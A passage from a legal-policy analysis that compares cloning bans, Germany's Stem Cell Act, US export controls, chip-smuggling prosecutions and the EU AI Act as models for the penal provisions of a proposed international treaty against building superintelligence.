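France can imprison a citizen for thirty years for trying to clone a baby, wherever she does it. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 set prison terms of up to three years, and its wording might have covered researchers' joint work with foreign laboratories that were acting legally. These laws apply to civilian scientists, most of whom hope to treat disease. That makes them a closer match than laws against terrorists and smugglers for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft, which would also stop people with good intentions. Governments tried to write a world treaty against human cloning between 2001 and 2005 but failed, even though almost all of them wanted to ban the birth of a cloned child.

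### How the UN treaty failed

To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell. If the egg divides, it becomes an embryo with nearly the same genes as the donor of the cell. A Scottish team produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb, where it might grow into a child. In therapeutic cloning, a scientist instead takes stem cells from the embryo after about five days, which destroys it. The cells can develop into almost any tissue and would match the donor's body. Both kinds of cloning use the same laboratory work to create the embryo and differ only in what happens to it afterward.

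France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Costa Rica, backed by the United States, wanted the treaty to ban therapeutic cloning too. Many governments that supported the broader ban held that destroying an embryo takes a human life. American officials also made the practical argument that once laboratories kept cloned embryos, nobody could make sure that none were implanted in a womb. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to ban reproductive cloning and let each state decide whether to allow cloning for research.

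In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning. A year later, according to the United Nations, it avoided another divisive vote by giving up the treaty and working on a non-binding declaration. The committee approved a text by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). On 8 March 2005 the Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. The United Nations (2005) still files the declaration under the agenda item "International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings".

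The United States, Germany, Italy and Mexico voted in favour. Britain, France, China, India, Japan and South Korea voted against. France and Germany, which had proposed the treaty, were on opposite sides. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against because the text lacked consensus.

The declaration asks states to ban human cloning in all its forms, "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with those values, or that states should ban only the forms that are. The British representative voted against the declaration, fearing the first reading. South Africa, which abstained, thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous and considered therapeutic cloning consistent with it because the research aims to protect life. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning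 ban* reports that countries which allowed therapeutic cloning said the vote would not affect their research, while the Bush administration's side claimed victory.

Costa Rica complained that a small group of states had rejected any mention of human life. Singapore's representative said that there was still unanimity against reproductive cloning, and that others had hijacked the original initiative. Singapore's argument seems stronger, because a narrow treaty would have left every government free to ban more at home, whereas the declaration changed nothing in the countries where scientists were doing the research. Supporters of a total ban could reply that a narrow treaty would have given therapeutic cloning a kind of approval, and that this approval would itself do harm.

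Negotiators on superintelligence would face a similar choice between banning only the final product and also banning work that leads to it but has other uses. Their position is harder because cloning has a clear last step, placing the embryo in a womb, which a court can recognise without ruling on embryo research. Training an AI system has no such step, so a treaty needs some limit on preparatory work, the kind of provision that divided governments over cloning. The Belgian approach might still help, since states could agree on one limit for the largest training runs and leave each member free to be stricter at home.

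### The Council of Europe's protocol

European governments had agreed on a narrower text. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) opened for signature in Paris that January, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly's birth. It prohibits any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It defines "genetically identical" as having the same genes in the nucleus. Without that definition, a defendant could have argued that a clone is not genetically identical because it inherits a few genes from the egg.

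The protocol leaves the definition of "human being" to national law, which allowed the Council of Europe to adopt a binding text on a question the UN could not settle. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born, so a Dutch scientist could clone an embryo for research without breaking the protocol. Another country could treat the same experiment as a violation.

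The protocol creates only a weak duty to punish. It has no penalty clause and relies on its parent convention on human rights and biomedicine, which requires "appropriate sanctions". These need not be criminal, so states have about as much freedom as under the penalty clause in the MIRI draft. Neither treaty obliges states to punish their nationals for what they do abroad, or to extradite or prosecute a suspect.

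About two dozen states have ratified the protocol. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* shows that Estonia signed on the first day and ratified in 2002, while Denmark signed the same day but has no ratification listed. Bosnia and Herzegovina joined only in 2015. States are still slowly joining the parent convention, which Armenia ratified in October 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025).

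Germany and Britain have joined neither the Council of Europe's biomedicine convention nor its protocol on cloning, for opposite reasons. Many Germans thought the convention did too little to protect people who cannot consent to research. Britain allowed scientists to create embryos for research, which the convention forbids, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Council of Europe Convention on Biomedicine and Human Rights, 1998*.

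Britain nevertheless passed a tougher law than the protocol requires. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the existing embryo statute did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts later overturned the ruling, but the episode shows the risk of defining a technology in law by its method. A law against large training runs could have the same weakness if developers found a way to build more capable models without them.

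### The French crime and its reach

French lawmakers also had to define cloning. According to a speech recorded by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the Senate replaced a definition based on asexual reproduction with one based on genetic identity. The new wording better matched cloning supporters' stated aim of copying a particular person. The speaker mentioned the Raelians, a religious group that announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence.

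France's bioethics law of 6 August 2004 placed reproductive cloning in a new category of "crimes against the human species", next to crimes against humanity in the penal code, according to AP-HP's *Présentation sommaire de la loi n° 2004-800 du 6 août 2004*, a summary by the Paris public hospitals. The text in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code* punishes anyone who carries out an intervention intended to bring about the birth of a clone, so the crime is complete even if no child is born.

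The Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, a question from a member of parliament to the justice minister, quotes a further offence of joining a group or agreement formed to prepare such a crime. The offence requires at least one material act of preparation. The maximum sentence is life, so someone who joins a group can be imprisoned for longer than someone who clones a person alone.

How far these offences extend abroad depends largely on how serious they are. France's *Code pénal* (Legifrance, 2019) divides offences by gravity into *crimes*, *délits* and *contraventions* (roughly felonies, lesser offences and petty ones). Under Article 113-6, a French national who commits a *crime* abroad can be punished in France even if the act was legal where it took place. For a *délit*, the act must normally be an offence in both countries.

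| Conduct | Maximum penalty | French nationals who act abroad | Foreigners living in France who act abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to bring about the birth of a clone | 30 years and €7.5 million | Covered | No special rule |
| Joining a group formed to prepare it | Life and €7.5 million | Covered | No special rule |
| Letting someone take one's cells or gametes (eggs or sperm) for it | 10 years and €150,000 | Covered | Covered |
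| Cloning embryos for therapy | 7 years | Covered only if also a crime there | No special rule |

The third offence is a *délit*, so parliament had to write an exception to extend it abroad. The exception, reproduced in French Business Law's *Article L2163-2*, removes the dual criminality requirement and covers people who habitually live in France as well as French nationals. It also lets prosecutors act without a complaint from the victim or an official report from the country concerned. A country where the act is legal would be unlikely to make such a report.

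France did not extend its ban on therapeutic cloning to its citizens abroad. According to a government answer to the Assemblée nationale, the offence carries seven years in prison, which makes it a *délit*. A French biologist who cloned embryos for research in Britain, with a British licence, would therefore commit no offence under French law. The French government appears to have wanted its law to apply to citizens abroad only for acts that nearly every other government agreed were wrong. This is consistent with its vote against the UN declaration.

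An AI statute could adopt much of this approach. If B classed unauthorised training as a felony and had a general rule like Article 113-6, its law would still apply to the engineer after a move to D, and B would need no special clause on nationals abroad. If B also adopted the rule on habitual residents, its law would reach foreigners who had lived in B for years, whom the Chemical Weapons Convention's nationality clause does not cover.

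The French provisions are untested. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby anywhere, and France appears never to have prosecuted anyone for it. The threat of prison may have deterred someone, but few scientists wanted to try. In 2006 the DFG, Germany's main public research funder, reported a worldwide consensus against reproductive cloning and supported the ban without reservation.

### The German Stem Cell Act

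Germany had much more trouble, because its law covered work that many scientists wanted to do. Since 1991 the Embryo Protection Act has banned the use of embryos for research, but it did not mention importing stem cells already taken from embryos abroad. According to Taupitz's *The German Stem Cell Act*, the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied to the DFG in 2000 for funding for a project that needed such cells. Politicians asked the DFG to delay its decision until parliament had decided on the issue.

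The resulting act took effect on 1 July 2002. It bans importing and using embryonic stem cells, with narrow exceptions. Researchers could get approval only for cells that a foreign laboratory had lawfully derived before 1 January 2002 from embryos left over from fertility treatment. The research also had to serve an eminent aim and not be possible by other means. Parliament chose a cutoff date that had already passed so that no German order could lead someone abroad to destroy another embryo.

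An AI treaty would also need a rule limiting demand, since a member could otherwise ban large training runs at home while its companies rented banned models from D. Taupitz doubts that the German rule saved any embryos. Laboratories worldwide wanted the cells, and a single cell line can supply many laboratories. A trained model is even easier to copy. A boycott by one small member would probably not discourage developers in D, though one by the United States and China together might.

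Under Section 13 of the act, anyone who imported or used embryonic stem cells without approval could go to prison for up to three years. The section did not specify where the use had to take place. Suppose a biologist in Munich plans an experiment with a colleague in London, who carries it out with cells derived in 2004. His work is legal in Britain. Lawyers saw several ways in which she might still be committing a crime:

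- If "use" included use abroad, she was assisting an offence. German law punishes people who assist from Germany even if the act is legal where it takes place.
- If "use" meant only use in Germany, there was no offence in London for her to assist. But if the two had divided the work as partners, a German court might treat his part as hers.
- If she was a professor at a state university, she probably counted as a public official, and German law applies to what officials do abroad in the course of their duties. Even a research visit to London was a risk.
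- On the broadest reading, the London colleague was an offender too, although he had never worked in Germany.

She could not protect herself by asking for permission, because the authority could approve only imports into Germany and use there. Taupitz considers this the best argument that the act never applied abroad. Many legal scholars agreed, but no court had confirmed it. An expert told the Bundestag, the German parliament, that liability for joint projects could be established only through a highly complex reading of the act together with the criminal code, which people outside criminal law could hardly follow.

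Courts applying the same reasoning to the example project would probably treat the engineer in B as an offender, because she and the company share the work and she does her part at home. The drafters of an AI treaty would want that result, but it caused trouble in Germany because the partner's work was lawful in the partner's country.

### What happened to collaboration

The DFG's *Stammzellforschung in Deutschland* (2006) reported that foreign scientists were increasingly refusing to work with German institutions or visit them because they feared prosecution. Joint publications were risky if the foreign partner had used cells newer than the act allowed. Germans who advised international bodies were unsure of their legal position when such cells were discussed. Young researchers were affected most, since training in a foreign laboratory might expose them to prosecution. The European Union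 planned to spend more than €50 million on this research from 2007, some of it from Germany, and the DFG expected the act to shut Germans out of many of the projects.

Other scientists confirmed part of this. EU-funded researchers said in a joint statement that the German and Italian laws restricted collaboration, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. A scientist at the University of Sheffield said the consequences for stem cell research in Europe were enormous. The German biologists' association VBIO (2008) counted only 29 approved experiments with embryonic stem cells by April 2008.

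The Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German group sceptical of genetic engineering, fairly replied that no case was on record. It dismissed a claim that young scientists feared having one foot in prison, and insisted that the penalties applied only inside Germany. The DFG also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted parliament to abolish both the cutoff date and the criminal penalties.

Researchers also faced obstacles other than the threat of prison. By 2006 only about 22 of the roughly 80 cell cultures from before the cutoff date were still usable, and laboratories had grown them with animal material that made them unsuitable for patients. Foreign patents covered most of them, so German companies saw little profit in the field. Scientists who avoided the field may have done so for these reasons, and the DFG gave no figures for refused collaborations. Still, the absence of prosecutions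 does not prove that the fear was unfounded. Even a small risk of a criminal record can be enough to make a scientist choose another project, and a lawyer could not have ruled out that risk.

### The amendment of 2008

The German parliament considered five bills in the spring of 2008, ranging from a complete ban on embryonic stem cells to repeal of the penalties. On 11 April it passed one of them by 346 votes to 228, with 6 abstentions. The Deutscher Bundestag (2008) explained in that bill that scientists who never touched embryonic cells could risk prosecution by joining an international project. The amendment moved the cutoff date to 1 May 2007 and limited the act, including its penalties, to imports and to cells located in Germany, but kept the maximum prison sentence of three years.

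A rival bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (2008), would have kept the old date but limited the penalties to cells in Germany, because its sponsors thought it inappropriate to threaten public officials working abroad with punishment. So even some members who wanted to keep the research rules strict did not want them to apply to scientists abroad.

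The amendment did not change the older ban on using embryos for research. According to Taupitz, a researcher in Germany who takes part in deriving stem cells abroad still commits a crime, even if the work is legal there. Germany continued to apply its criminal law abroad to deriving the cells, which it considered the most wrong, but gave this up for their later use, much as France extended only its ban on reproductive cloning. Taupitz also argues from principle that states may prosecute some crimes wherever they happen because all states recognise the wrong, but they have no common view of what protection an embryo in a laboratory deserves.

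An AI treaty would provide some of that common view among its members. The German problem would return wherever a member's researchers worked with colleagues in a state that had stayed out, or where two members defined prohibited research differently. The MIRI draft forbids states to fund, teach or publish such research, and a national law that copied the list could make it a crime to co-write a paper on more efficient training with a colleague in D. The draft would let researchers ask where the boundary lies, which the Munich biologist could not do for work abroad, but this would help only if national courts accepted the answer as a defence.

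### Where AI differs

Cloning involves fewer people than AI development. Perhaps a few hundred scientists worked on Germany's 29 experiments, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of technical staff, and many more researchers elsewhere work on methods that could make training cheaper. A vague law on AI development would therefore frighten more people, and they could more easily move to a country without one.

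AI also has far more money behind it than cloning or stem cell research did. Reproductive cloning had almost no paying customers, and German companies had little stake in stem cells when the law was at its strictest. Scientists and their funding agency still persuaded parliament to narrow the act within six years. AI companies could lobby much harder by pointing to revenue and jobs, and a government might give way soon after the law took effect.

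Enforcement is easier for AI than for cloning because of the equipment involved. Cloning an embryo takes a microscope, very fine needles and a supply of human eggs, so any well-equipped fertility clinic could attempt it. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used more than 2,000 eggs in experiments that he falsely claimed had produced cloned stem cells, and outsiders learned how many only afterwards. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The authorities had not learned of his work in time to stop him. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, because China had no specific offence for what he had done. The legislature later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

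Large training runs need thousands of chips, which inspectors can look for. A state could therefore enforce a limit on these runs mainly against data centres and the companies that hire them, with less need to threaten individual scientists. Research on better algorithms, however, may need only a few chips and is about as hard to observe as work on embryos. To enforce a ban on it, a state would have to rely on the kind of threat to individuals that made foreign scientists wary of working with Germans.

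## Export controls and the EU AI Act, which reach AI work abroad without a treaty

Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or machines. The United States uses this dependence to apply its criminal law to AI hardware in other countries, without a treaty and without asking other states to pass matching laws. The European Union applies its AI rules to foreign developers by setting conditions for selling in its market. Both methods can affect people in state D, which has joined no treaty. But neither the United States nor the European Union designed its rules to prevent superintelligence, and both sets of rules leave a lot of dangerous work lawful.

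### Jurisdiction that follows the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. According to the April 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the items covered include everything in the United States, everything of American origin wherever it is, and foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25 per cent. An Nvidia server assembled in California therefore remains under American jurisdiction after a Malaysian company resells it to a Singaporean one.

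The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover goods with nothing American inside them. It applies to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. For example, the rule may cover an AI chip designed by a Chinese firm and made in a Taiwanese factory if the factory tests the chip on a machine developed from the listed American technology. The rule has separate versions for Russia, Iran, Chinese supercomputers and certain blacklisted companies, among others. In April 2026 the version for advanced AI chips applied to shipments to any country. Whether an item under American jurisdiction needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who is buying it.

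In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the idea from chips to trained models, treating a data centre as a plant and the weights of certain models as the plant's product. The rule covered unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft. If the engineer in the example project had trained a model of that size on Nvidia chips in C, she would not have needed an American licence for the training, but she might have needed one to send the model to the company in A, even if nobody involved was American.

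BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, then rescinded it in November 2026 and removed the control on weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No other government appears to have claimed jurisdiction over a foreign model because of the chips that trained it. An AI treaty's members could claim jurisdiction this way over models in non-member countries, as long as the members still controlled the supply of chips.

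### American nationals and foreign colleagues

A second set of rules applies to people. Without a licence, the U.S. regulation *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* forbids such persons to support work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives or missiles in many countries, or military intelligence in China, Russia and some other states. "Support" includes any job or service that a person knows "may assist or benefit" the work. "U.S. person" covers citizens, permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and American companies with their foreign branches, so it is wider than the nationality clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

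Since October 2022 the same section has also restricted help for advanced chip factories in China. Americans need a licence to ship foreign-made equipment to these factories, to arrange such shipments, or to service the machines. Soon after the rule appeared, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, without any court first having to convict anyone. BIS later exempted people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a list of friendly countries. Clerical staff are also exempt.

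Suppose B is the United States. If the engineer moved to China to maintain machines in an advanced chip factory, she would need a licence. If she moved there to train a huge language model on chips already in the country, she would usually not need one, unless she knew that the model might help a weapons programme or military intelligence. Adding large training runs to the list of activities that require a licence would close this gap. BIS probably could not do this alone, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 specifies which kinds of activity by Americans abroad it may control. Congress would have to amend the act.

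Under the deemed export rule, explaining controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, or letting her see controlled source code, also counts as exporting it to her country. BIS looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who has given up Chinese citizenship for Canadian citizenship counts as Canadian. A similar rule applies when a company abroad shares American technology with an employee from a third country. If A were the United States, the company might need a licence before the engineer from B could read some of its code.

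BIS does not control published technology, or the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. A researcher who discovers a cheaper way to train models could therefore publish it worldwide without a licence, but might need one to tell a single foreign colleague in private. The MIRI draft, by contrast, restricts publication. BIS also does not treat sending unclassified technology or software abroad with approved end-to-end encryption as an export, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in a country under an American arms embargo.

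### Renting chips in another country

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best Nvidia chips could often rent them from a data centre elsewhere. BIS restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

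The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same figure from TechCrunch.

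The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a foreign data centre starts to sell this much computing power to a restricted customer, its owner must obtain American permission. According to The Vanguard USA, owners who already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect or face export restrictions. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

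If A were China, this rule would cover the data-centre owner in C, whatever his nationality. He would have to check who his customers are and who owns them, which the MIRI draft does not clearly require of him. But the rule depends on where the customer is based and does not limit what the customer may train. An Indian or British company could rent 100,000 chips in C for a run of any size. Even a Chinese company could rent just under 750 chips without a licence. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, those chips would pass their banned threshold of 10^24 operations in about sixteen days.

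The United States can put pressure on C's government as well. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. The threat of these measures might influence a small state more than a reminder from a treaty secretariat would.

### Two smuggling cases

Under the Export Control Reform Act, anyone who wilfully breaks the rules, wilfully attempts or conspires to do so, or aids and abets a violation can be imprisoned for up to twenty years and fined up to $1 million, according to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service. "Wilfully" generally means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation prohibited it. The Commerce Department can also impose civil fines without proving wilfulness.

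The largest known case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer that is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the indictment, unsealed in March 2026, of Wally Liaw, an American co-founder and board member of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretended to be the final user. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

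The group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in rented warehouses to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors to count chips, and inspectors who only read labels can miss a fraud that they would detect by switching the machines on.

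Prosecutors charged each man with three conspiracies: to violate the export act, to smuggle goods, and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to twenty years in prison and the others up to five each. Conspiracy charges suit a scheme like this because prosecutors do not have to prove which shipment each man handled.

Police arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Liaw was soon released on bail, and a court held Sun for a bail hearing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China*. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including a further conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, relaying a Taiwanese newspaper, gives 8 September 2027 as his sentencing date. Liaw has pleaded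 not guilty.

Chang was still missing when Sun entered his plea. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, so if Chang is there, American prosecutors would need Taiwan to cooperate voluntarily. Taiwan could also try him if his conduct broke Taiwanese law. Its prosecutors have brought such cases, indicting nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

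That article mainly concerns Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company near Los Angeles, whom federal agents arrested on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork to send restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, where exports then needed no licence, and that the Chinese government was a buyer. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money, and has not yet been tried. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because he might flee, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

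In one order described in the indictment, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, and that an alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the buyer received 216, enough to pass 10^24 operations in about 54 days. The November 2026 rule addresses this route by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned recipients (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

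American prosecutors have done better against these suspects than European prosecutors did against most of Khan's suppliers. They had a law that carried long sentences and gave them jurisdiction everywhere the goods went, and in the Super Micro case they arrested two of the three suspects within about a year of the main shipments. But the servers had already reached China. The charges cover only moving the chips, and training models on them is not in itself an American offence.

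### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, the same month that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones. The bill would punish research as well as trade. It would ban importing AI technology from China or exporting it there. It would also forbid Americans to invest in Chinese AI, or to conduct AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies on a broad list.

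Under the bill, illegal imports and exports would carry the penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, up to twenty years in prison. Critics pointed out that someone who downloaded DeepSeek's model might be importing Chinese technology. Forbidden research would instead be punished by fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company, and by the loss of federal contracts and grants. The bill went to a Senate committee and appears to have gone no further.

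Under this bill, an American engineer could not join a Chinese project, but she could do the same research in California or with a company in Brazil. A treaty against superintelligence would need to ban the work itself, whatever the partner's nationality. The bill could also have repeated Germany's experience with stem cells, since American and Chinese scientists often write papers together, and many of those papers have no connection with dangerous systems.

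### American statutes that do not state their reach

Hawley's ban on research in China applies abroad because its text names China. Without such words, courts would presume that it applied only within the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, claiming that it had misled them about its American mortgage business. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the securities statute did not mention foreign transactions. "When a statute gives no clear indication of an extraterritorial application, it has none," Justice Scalia wrote. Congress responded within a month with a law that let the government bring some fraud cases involving conduct abroad.

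*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out the method that US courts now use to decide whether a statute applies abroad. A court first asks whether the statute clearly does so. If not, it asks what the statute mainly regulates, and whether that took place in the United States. In this case, the European Community and 26 of its member states had sued an American tobacco group under the racketeering statute, over an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. The justices found that the ban on racketeering covers foreign conduct to the extent that the underlying crimes do, but that a private plaintiff can recover only for an injury suffered in the United States.

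Suppose Congress carried out an AI treaty by enacting only that "no person may train a model above 10^24 operations without a permit". The Supreme Court has held that general words such as "any" do not show an intention to cover foreign conduct, and it would probably read "no person" the same way. If an American engineer in Portugal trained such a model on chips in Iceland, her lawyer would argue that the statute regulates training and that no training took place in the United States.

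A prosecutor could cite one older case, *United States v. Bowman* (1922), in which the court allowed the trial of Americans who had plotted abroad to defraud a government-owned shipping company. It reasoned that some crimes against the government are as likely to happen abroad as at home. Lower courts still rely on *Bowman*, but a training run does not obviously harm the government the way a false invoice does. The treaty might also help, since judges may consider a statute's context, but they would still be interpreting the words Congress had passed. Congress could avoid the argument by adding a sentence that extends the offence to American nationals, residents and companies anywhere. The Export Control Reform Act already does something similar by controlling certain activities of Americans "wherever located".

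### The EU AI Act and the foreign laboratory

Article 2 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. A provider whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train must normally notify the European Commission, assess the risks the model poses and reduce them.

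Fines for prohibited practices such as social scoring can reach 7 per cent of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. For providers of general-purpose models the maximum is 3 per cent or €15 million, again whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market, which may cost a large company more than the fine. The act contains no prison terms, but member states may add their own offences. In 2025 Italy made spreading harmful deepfakes punishable by up to five years in prison, though that law does not concern training.

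The EU AI Act has little effect on a laboratory that sells nothing in the EU. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research, and systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. If the company in A trains an enormous model and uses it only to speed up its own research, it has no duties under the act, even if C is France and the chips are in Marseille. European legislators tied the rules to sale because they wanted safe products, whereas people who fear superintelligence worry about what happens in the laboratory, possibly before anyone plans to sell anything.

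When a company does want European customers, the method works with little diplomatic friction. The company chooses to enter the market, so its home government can hardly say that the EU is regulating conduct unconnected to Europe.

Any state where a foreign company does business has some of the same leverage. In 2026 Australia opened an inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI is an American company, but its Australian customers give it a strong reason to cooperate. Such an inquiry can begin only after an incident, and a developer with no business in Australia could ignore it.

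### Objections, and the reply from the supply chain

Governments have objected for decades to American rules that control goods abroad. In June 1982, to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline, the Reagan administration extended its export ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so owning them cannot place a European firm under American law. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American manufacturer, to deliver its compressors to the Soviet Union. Washington then barred the subsidiary from receiving American goods, but lifted the measures that November.

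China has turned the objection into law. Rules its Commerce Ministry issued in January 2021 let the ministry forbid Chinese companies and individuals from complying with a foreign law that it considers wrongly applied abroad. Anyone who suffers losses because someone complied can sue that person in a Chinese court. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, lets the government freeze assets and refuse visas in response to foreign sanctions. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the warning might be breaking Chinese law.

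The data-centre owner in C could therefore face an American prosecution if he served a Chinese customer without a licence, and a lawsuit in China if he turned the customer away. Under the BIS regulations, obeying a foreign law does not excuse anyone from American law. If China and the United States had both joined a treaty, he would have one rule to follow.

China has also copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that some products made abroad would need a Chinese export licence if certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and chip-making equipment, made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a September rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. BIS recorded the US suspension as lasting until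 9 November 2026.

Defenders of the American approach reply that it works whatever other governments think of it, because nobody can make advanced chips without American tools. In 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 29 per cent the following year. TSMC complied because it could not run its factories without American machines and software, not because it feared that American police would arrest its managers in Taiwan.

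This reply is persuasive, but supply-chain power has limits. In 2024 analysts found silicon made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. Chinese factories have also learned to make fairly advanced chips, partly with equipment bought before the controls tightened. Supply-chain power works well against a country like D, which has no chip industry. It is weaker against China, and it cannot restrain the United States, whose companies are training the largest models.

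## What the cases share, where they differ, and a penal article built from them

None of the treaties, resolutions and national laws that come closest to a ban on superintelligence settles all six questions well. Their answers compare as follows:

| Regime | Conduct | Earliest crime | State of mind | Who is liable | Where | If a state fails to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, prohibited research, unmonitored chips | Research, though penalties need not be criminal | Not specified for individuals | Researchers and organisations | "Within its jurisdiction", undefined | Sanctions, possibly force |
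| Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, making, keeping, transferring or using the weapons, or helping | Development | Purpose decides what counts as a weapon | People and companies | Territory, and nationals abroad | Reminders and advice; members may suspend its rights |
| Resolution 1540 | Private work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Attempt, assistance or finance | Not specified | Anyone without a state's lawful authority | Not specified | Reports and offers of help |
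| Laws used against the Khan network | Unlicensed exports; in South Africa, also manufacture | Manufacture or shipment | Buyer's purpose usually irrelevant | Mostly individual suppliers | Mostly the prosecuting state's territory | Nothing |
| Palermo Convention | Organised crime for gain | Agreement, or an active part in a group | Intent or knowledge | People and companies | Territory; nationals abroad optional | Review by other members |
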